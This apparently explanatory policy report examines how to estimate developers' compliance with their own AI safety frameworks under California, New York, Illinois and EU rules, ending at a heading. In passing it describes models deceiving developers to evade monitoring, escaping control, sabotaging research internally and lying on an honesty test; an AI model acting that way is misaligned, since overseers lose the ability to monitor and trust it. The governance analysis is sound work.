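# Estimating true compliance with AI safety commitments when developers decide their own scope

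## What developers have promised and who decides when a promise applies

The companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies, called safety frameworks, on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. A framework names the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protective measures the developer will take if a model has them. Since 2025, three American states have passed laws that require large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the European Union's AI rules include a similar arrangement. But in nearly every case, the developer runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the extra measures are required. The last step is a scope decision, a judgement about whether a duty applies to a given model, use or incident.

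Developers' scope decisions make compliance hard to measure. Suppose a developer releases a model and publishes nothing about extra safeguards against biological misuse. The model may be too weak to need them, or the developer may have skipped required work, and outsiders can't tell which. This is null compliance, in which nobody can read a missing disclosure as a breach because the regulated party decides whether the rule applies. Regulators and researchers therefore can't count how often developers break their promises and have to estimate it.

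### How a safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025 there were twelve, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares clause by clause. Under most of them, if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will take certain measures before going further. The level of capability that triggers those measures is called a capability threshold.

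In the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that METR quoted, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the field, and the help must go beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches this threshold without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must have suitable security controls in place during development. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that could carry out the whole engineering process with no human involved. For these models, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

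The "then" part of this commitment is fairly concrete, but the "if" part requires a lot of judgement. Somebody has to decide which tests stand in for a novice in a laboratory, what score counts as meaningful help, and whether the testers pushed the model hard enough to show what it can do. Anthropic's corresponding threshold leaves as much room for judgement, because it depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with something like an undergraduate science degree. Microsoft deliberately chose qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. Magic and xAI rely more on numerical benchmarks, which an outsider could in principle rerun.

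Not all the policies have the full structure. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, all but those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Only seven included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. If testing is not thorough, a developer can truthfully report that a dangerous model fell below the threshold.

A declared model is one that its developer says has crossed a threshold, or treats as if it had. An undeclared crossing occurs when a developer has not declared a model, but an independent assessor with full access would find that the model had crossed a threshold.

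### From pledges to laws

The frameworks began as voluntary documents. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more have joined since. Outsiders could easily check online whether a company had kept that promise. Every signatory had agreed to publish a framework, so any without one had missed its pledge. Twelve of the twenty have published one, which is a compliance figure of sorts. It was much harder to see what a company had to do under its framework after publishing it, and no authority could punish a company for ignoring it.

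California was the first to change that. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Its successor, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, dropped the audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty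 of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, the state enforces safety promises that developers write and can rewrite themselves. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law gives no official the power to reject the change.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on March 27, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical, but the wording differs slightly. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a developer has to describe "in detail" how it handles each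 item, including its own thresholds, while in California it only has to describe its approach. Penalties are higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *New York S 8828*.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits start a year later. Its penalties are the same as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

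The EU's AI Act of 2024, by contrast, puts duties directly on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. A developer that signs the Code must define tiers of risk for its models. Under Measure 4.1, which METR reproduces, these tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. The last condition is sensible because it keeps developers from running out of thresholds, but each developer still sets the thresholds for its own models. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the providers' duties.

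### Four scope decisions

Each regime depends on four decisions: whether the law covers the company, whether it covers the model, whether the model has crossed a threshold, and whether an incident is reportable. The three states have nearly the same rules on all four.

| Decision | California, New York, Illinois | European Union | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue; the company applies the test to itself | Any provider of a covered model on the EU market; no revenue test | Mostly, from accounts and press reports |
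| Model | More than 10^26 operations of training compute; the developer does the count | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the provider notifies, the Commission can overrule | Roughly, by estimating compute |
| Threshold | The developer sets the threshold and runs the tests | The same, within the Code's conditions | Not without access to the model and the test results |
| Incident | The developer applies a definition in the statute | The provider applies a definition in the Act | Only if the harm becomes public |

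Revenue and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training a model) have true values that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, though an outsider may estimate them incorrectly. The California Legislature requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must weigh, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify those definitions. This requirement covers only the first two rows of the table. No similar provision covers capability thresholds, which are the hardest to verify.

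Even the model row is less firm than it looks, because the compute count includes later fine-tuning and other changes, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run. A "substantially modified" model needs a new public report, and under SB 53 the developer describes in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. The report is also due only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties, so a model that stays inside the company never needs one. For models in internal use, a large developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Those summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, which would make it an unlisted model.

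Whether a developer must report an incident depends partly on fact and partly on its own judgement. SB 53 has four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after the developer loses control of it. In the fourth, a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that catches its model doing this but concludes that the risk hasn't materially increased doesn't have to report it. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Illinois gives them 72 hours, and in the engrossed version (the text before final passage) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures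 Act*, that period starts when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes the deadline harder to delay, since the 72 hours can start before the developer concludes that there was an incident.

### Who can check

In California, mostly nobody outside the company checks its decision about when a promise applies, unless something has already gone wrong. The Office of Emergency Services reviews developers' incident reports and may look at reports from the public. Only the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 gives neither office a routine right to inspect a model, see raw test results or send in an auditor. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would seem to protect an honest mistake about a threshold. The civil penalty clause covers only large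 developers, so a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a report and disclose incidents, but faces no penalty under that clause if it doesn't.

Staff are probably the most promising source of information. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who tell the Attorney General about a violation or a serious danger. This protection covers employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, who are most likely to know that a threshold decision was wrong. However, tips alone are not enough to work out a compliance rate.

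Moses (2026), an advocate, criticizes this gap in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Moses complains that current duties consist mainly of disclosures that developers write about themselves, and wants laboratories to accept more outside evaluators. Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, set up government-credentialed auditors and, from 2029, a mandatory register of AI auditors, but Moses points out that neither law requires developers to hire one. Newsom's administration has since taken a similar view. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of November 18, recommends that the state, rather than the companies, write baseline standards, and that independent testing and verification be compulsory from training through deployment. These proposals would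 need legislation.

The case for SB 53 as it stands rests on how little is known so far. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an evidence dilemma in which regulating too early may lock in bad policy and regulating too late may leave people exposed. They propose that companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, likewise finds that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

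This is a good argument for letting developers write their own thresholds, but a much weaker one for letting them alone judge whether a model has crossed one. A state could let each company write its own framework and still send someone to check the test results against it. The Carnegie paper seems to accept this, since it says that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. For now, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report.

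New York has gone a little further. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows that office to make rules and consider extra reporting duties. An early draft of SB 53 would have given California's Attorney General rulemaking power over the law's key definitions, but the final version dropped it. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed and can fine a company $1,000 for each day a filing is missing or false, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). The Attorney General's new unit will investigate potential harms as well as enforce the state's AI laws,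 according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported, also in November, that a proposed second version of the act would add audits by state-licensed auditors. The public list helps determine which companies the law covers, but outsiders have to look elsewhere for information about models.

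Among the states, Illinois comes closest to a real check. The engrossed text gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report. An auditor with that access could examine a scope decision and ask why a model stayed undeclared, but it is unclear whether auditors will. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who still measures compliance against the developer's own framework, so a company with a very high threshold could pass every year. The text also doesn't require the auditor to examine each model.

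On paper, the European Commission has the strongest powers. The AI Act allows it to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk when the provider has not reported it. But these powers apply case by case, and a few investigations into suspicious models wouldn't show how common breaches are among the rest.

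### The rate an outsider wants to know

The quantity at stake in all this is the non-compliance rate: of the models truly subject to a duty, the share for which the developer did not meet it. Write *d* for the number of declared models, and *b* for those declared models with an unmet duty, meaning that the developer did not carry out a promised measure. Write *c* for the number of undeclared crossings. Then

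non-compliance rate = (*b* + *c*) / (*d* + *c*)

The formula counts every undeclared crossing as a breach. This is nearly true by definition, because a developer that applied the full measures to a model would be treating it as declared. The formula also treats every declared model as subject to the duty, including those a developer declared out of caution.

Models that crossed a threshold without being declared, *c*, belong in both the count of breaches and the count of models the commitments covered. An estimate based only on declared models omits them from both and gives *b*/*d*. As long as at least one declared model complied, each undeclared crossing pushes the true breach rate further above that figure.

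A hypothetical example shows how far the visible rate of noncompliance can be from the true rate. Suppose developers train 100 models in a year and declare 30 of them. Outsiders know about 62 of the undeclared models but not the other 8. Three of the declared models have an unmet duty, and outsiders have found all three, so the visible rate is 3 in 30, or 10%. If none of the 70 undeclared models has crossed a threshold, the true rate is also 10%. If 10 of them have, and therefore have unmet duties too, the true rate is 13 in 40, or about 33%. If all 70 have, it is 73%. The published record of the 30 declared models gives no evidence about which of these rates is correct. An outsider unaware of the 8 unlisted models would calculate a worst case of 65 in 92, or about 71%, and would not know that this was too low.

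## What a count of published disclosures measures

The clearest evidence on what missing disclosures mean comes from hiring software. New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias. They must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. As with AI safety frameworks, the regulated company decides whether the rules apply to it, because coverage depends on how an employer uses its software, which mostly only the employer knows.

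### New York City's hiring law

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained 155 Cornell University students to look for the disclosures. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added large internship providers and some employers from a pilot study, removed those far from New York, and drew 391 at random. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined applicant might. They kept anything that looked relevant, and the researchers then removed the false positives. Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

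An employer that posted no audit may still have complied with Local Law 144, so the researchers did not conclude that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software with only one of them covered. *New Research*, an account by Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, gives the example of an employer that has AI analyze a candidate's voice and body language but gives a couple of other factors equal weight. The law does not require that employer to have an audit, but someone reading its careers page could not tell whether it was exempt or in violation.

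Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing disclosure. The employer may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that its lawyers would rather not publish. It may have sent its notices by email, or posted the documents somewhere the students didn't look. Some of these are breaches and some are legal, but in every case the students would have found nothing. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

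Some clues about the mix come from Consumer Reports, which emailed the employers to check the findings. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Two sent audit reports that the students had missed, which suggests that the search overlooked a fair number. But the employers chose whether to reply, and outsiders can't check their judgment that the law doesn't apply to them.

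Other evidence also suggests hidden breaches. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool that was in scope and then declined to post it. At least one employer had taken down a report with poor results before the students began searching, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York. The published results also look suspiciously good. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors in the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Some of the missing audits are therefore very likely breaches, but the study's data don't show how many. The share of the 391 employers that illegally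 failed to post an audit could be anywhere from zero to about 95%.

A longer search makes the count of disclosures more complete, but it doesn't show how many employers owed one. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours over more than a year and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The paper also cites an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the city's definition, so comparing the two figures could overstate noncompliance.

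Not every published report comes from an employer that was required to publish one. Wright and colleagues found an employer that had posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying it believed the law didn't cover its tool. Cautious companies may comply when they don't have to, as a developer does when it declares a model that an independent assessor would place below the threshold.

### What the State Comptroller found

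A count of disclosures also depends on who reads them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how well the city agency enforced the AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the agency reviewed 32 companies' posted bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

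The Comptroller blamed the agency's procedures. The agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these reviews but didn't use it or consult the city's technology office. The Comptroller presumed that the same failings affected the agency's work beyond the 32 companies.

The 17 problems are potential because nobody has ruled on them. The Comptroller was auditing the agency, which determines whether an employer has violated the law, and an employer might have a good explanation. One company's audit could also contain several problems, so the count doesn't show that 17 of the 32 companies, or 53%, broke the law. Still, the gap between 1 and 17 is too wide for the agency's figure to be a useful measure of compliance, even among companies that had published something.

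According to DLA Piper, all 32 companies had posted an audit, so they had at least acted as if the law applied to them. They correspond to declared models in the AI case, and the 17 problems the Comptroller found are possible unmet duties. The review provides no information about employers that had wrongly decided they were out of scope.

The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the agency. A low number of complaints therefore partly reflected how the hotline routed calls. The agency has agreed to fix the routing and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help determine whether a tool is in scope, because an inspector can see how much weight a recruiter gives its output.

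### Scoring AI developers from public evidence

Researchers who study AI developers face the same problem and have mostly dealt with it by choosing a scoring rule. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, protecting model weights and watermarking AI-generated images. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on each one, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point if the researchers found documents showing it had done what the indicator described, and no point if the documents were insufficient or they found none.

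The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 76% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives the average for this commitment as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores the paper reports for individual companies.

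Wang and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of this method. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report anything publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven and published nothing. Good security teams have reasons not to describe their defences. One indicator covers whether a company shares non-public information with the government, which the researchers had to judge from public documents. OpenAI and Anthropic received the point because they had announced agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The researchers defend their rule as fair, because each company controls what it publishes, and argue that companies that make public promises should show how they keep them. These are good reasons to publish the scores and press companies to say more, but they do not turn a score of zero into evidence that a company broke its promise.

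The study also scores duties that don't apply to a company inconsistently, so they can raise or lower its score depending on the commitment. Watermarking had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. The average among the eight companies that make them was 84%. For securing model weights, the researchers note that some signatories largely don't develop models and so have little need for extra security. Yet a company with no weights to protect and nothing to publish would score zero on that commitment, the same as a developer that left its weights unguarded.

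SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, asks a different question. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the text of twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%. (SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.)

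These grades measure what companies promise, and Stelling and colleagues say that practice may be better or worse. They also depend only on whether a commitment is present, so a developer can get credit for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch anything. Grades like these can't substitute for compliance rates and may even be inversely related to them. SaferAI gives low scores to frameworks full of phrases like "we may consider", which are almost impossible to break, and high scores to companies that make many firm promises and so have many more chances to break one.

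### Three ways to code missing evidence

A study that used two scoring rules side by side shows most clearly how much the choice of rule matters. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) checked 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, against the EU's AI Act, its data protection law (the GDPR) and a voluntary American framework. They searched the reports and accompanying data automatically, largely for keywords suggesting that a company had monitored its system, reported the incident or met other duties.

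For the AI Act, the researchers counted 77% of the incidents as non-compliant because there was no evidence of the monitoring that the Act requires after a high-risk system goes on sale. For the GDPR, they judged that 219 incidents fell under the law and put 92% of those in a separate category, "insufficient evidence". They counted 4% as non-compliant and about 4% as compliant. Much of the difference between the two non-compliance figures comes from how the researchers coded missing evidence, so the figures don't show that companies obey the GDPR far better than the AI Act.

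The GDPR percentages correspond to 9 breaches, 8 cases of compliance and 202 unknowns. The table applies three coding rules to these counts and to the 92 models that outsiders know of in the invented example. Of those models, 30 are declared, with 3 unmet duties, and 62 are undeclared.

| If missing evidence counts as | Breach rate, 219 GDPR incidents | Breach rate, 92 known models (invented) |
|---|---|---|
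| A breach | 211 of 219, or 96% | 65 of 92, or 71% |
| Compliance | 9 of 219, or 4% | 3 of 92, or 3% |
| Unknown, and left out | 9 of 17, or 53% | 3 of 30, or 10% |

The companies' behaviour is the same in every row. Leaving out the unknown cases gives an accurate rate only if they resemble the known ones, and companies with something to hide are less likely to publish. Counting the unknown cases as compliance can produce an impossible figure. In the invented example, the true breach rate can't be below 10%, the rate among declared models. The 3% comes from adding 62 models to the denominator without knowing whether the duty applied to any of them. Wright and colleagues gave no breach rate, which was right for the evidence they had.

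The incident study also has a scope problem because its sample starts in 2020. The EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, so many of the companies had no such duty to monitor when their systems failed. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documents may reflect a reporting gap, and say they are not making legal findings. They argue, reasonably, that a missing safeguard and a missing record both weaken public accountability, but only the missing safeguard would breach a duty to monitor.

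The researchers' most striking result is also partly due to how they coded the incidents. Of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring, 87.5% counted as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders revealed. But the researchers counted how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so the two groups were bound to differ. They also point out that companies probably fix many internally detected problems without the public hearing of them.

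### What disclosure counts can show

Disclosure counts measure openness, which is worth tracking. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models and practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Changes in method affect this trend. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which accounted for much of the rise. In 2025 they changed the indicators and added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Following one company on one item is safer. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

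Counting also works when a duty binds everyone on a known list, as the Seoul pledge did. Stelling and colleagues could name signatories without a published framework, such as Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Counting works for promises without a capability condition too. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Outsiders could notice this without knowing how dangerous Grok 4 was. Laws can create more duties of this kind. If every large developer had to publish a short statement for each new model saying whether it had crossed a threshold and why, a missing statement would be a breach. The statement could still be wrong, so such a law would be better at exposing missing statements than bad scope decisions.

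Comparing documents can reveal what no single document shows. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks that Zhu could retrieve. Where developers had published their own accounts of revisions, readers couldn't fully identify 64% of the material changes from those accounts. For 30% of the material changes, the accounts didn't mention even the general type of commitment that changed. About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold of "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" for AI that speeds up AI research. The next version dropped the number and the dates, while the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

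The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Zhu did the coding with help from Anthropic's Claude models, and only language models checked it. The models often disagreed about whether an account described a change fully or partly, which affects the 64% much more than the 30%. But anyone can check the individual examples against the published texts.

Old versions of a framework matter because a model may have crossed a threshold that the current version no longer contains. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published that August, omitted those thresholds. The draft may not have bound xAI to anything, but an outsider who read only the final version could not have known that the thresholds had existed.

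## Deciding what counts as a breach

Before estimating how often developers break their promises, an outsider has to decide what to count, which promise to check, and who judges whether the developer kept it. Each choice can greatly change the estimated rate, even if the developers' behaviour stays the same.

### What to count

Most safety frameworks attach their duties to models, which makes the model the obvious unit for counting breaches, but it is often unclear where one model ends and the next begins. Gallagher describes a case involving Google in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their commitments. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, while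 Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations covered Deep Think because it ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Only Google knows whether there was a new underlying model to evaluate, but outsiders can see the versions that users get, so it is better here to apply the promise to versions. On that reading, the jump in the score is strong evidence that the promise applied.

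Developers sometimes release one model as two products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. Both products have the same underlying capabilities, so if the model crosses a capability threshold, that should count as one crossing, not two. But a safeguard could be missing from one product and present in the other.

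Other duties apply to an incident, as a duty to report does, or to a model's use inside the company, as some safeguards do, rather than to the model itself. Internal use may begin long before a release. The simplest rule is to count whatever the text of the duty names and to keep rates for different units separate, because a rate of missed incident reports can't be averaged with a rate of missing safeguards.

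### Which promise, and which version of it

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two documents. Anthropic has long had its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. Gallagher calls the newer document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding measures attached. If that is right, Anthropic could break a promise in its scaling policy without breaking the framework it wrote for the law. An outsider therefore has to specify whether the rate covers published promises or legal duties.

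Whether a developer breached a commitment also depends on which version applied when it tested the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Models that Anthropic tested before the change should be judged by the old thresholds, and later ones by the new thresholds, so that outsiders don't accuse a developer of breaking a rule that didn't exist yet.

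Even when a commitment sets a numerical threshold, the developer can still decide which models it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI didn't dispute the score but said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models do.

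### Three standards for judging a case

Someone also has to interpret the promise and establish the facts. There are at least three ways to do this.

Under the developer's own reading, the developer supplies both the interpretation and the facts, so a breach counts only if the developer admits it. The resulting count is a minimum, and probably a low one. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's scaling policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

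Under a plain reading, a commitment means what a careful reader who knows the field would take the published text to require. Assessors then compare that requirement with the public facts, including the developer's own test results. Anyone can repeat this, and it doesn't depend on what the developer says it meant. But the public facts may be limited, and the text may support more than one meaning.

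An independent assessor with full access applies the same published text but has better facts, because they can test the model, read the raw results and internal records, and question staff. The definition of an undeclared crossing is based on what such an assessor would find, and this standard is the hardest to meet in practice.

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows that real assessors can be far from having full access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a much deeper study. Anthropic shared a large amount of private data for it but redacted most of the evidence that METR found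 most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public couldn't check much of the reasoning behind them.

The invented example shows how much the standards can differ. Of its 30 declared models, 3 have an unmet duty on a plain reading. Suppose the developers admit to one and argue that the text didn't require the missing measures in the other two. Suppose also that an assessor examines all 100 models, agrees about the 3, and finds 10 undeclared crossings.

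| Standard (invented example) | Breaches | Models subject to the duty | Non-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own reading | 1 | 30 | 3% |
| Plain reading of the text | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| Assessor with full access | 13 | 40 | 33% |

The rates won't necessarily rise in this order, because an assessor might find that a developer had privately carried out a measure that outsiders thought was missing.

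### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rates it High for cybersecurity, the first model the company had treated that way. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three tests of hacking skill. In one, a set of simulated networks, it succeeded in 80% of scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI responded with safeguards against customer misuse, such as monitoring conversations and verifying some users' identities.

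The dispute is about a different set of safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from doing harm inside OpenAI, for example by sabotaging research. OpenAI had been monitoring internal use for about five months, but only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. The Midas Project considered the High rating enough to require the extra safeguards.

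OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation.

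OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, because a model that can hack but can't sustain a plan is less dangerous to its own developer. But accepting that reading doesn't settle the case, because the evidence on the model's autonomy is mixed. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy, yet it also described the hacking results there as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. However, the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations.

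OpenAI treated the model as having High cyber capability because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy even though it couldn't measure that well. If OpenAI had applied the same precaution to autonomy, even its own interpretation would probably have required the extra safeguards.

There was a breach on the critics' reading of the text but not on the developer's, and an assessor could accept either. OpenAI called success on the three hacking tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability, so the model may never have crossed the cyber threshold.

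### The missing risk tiers

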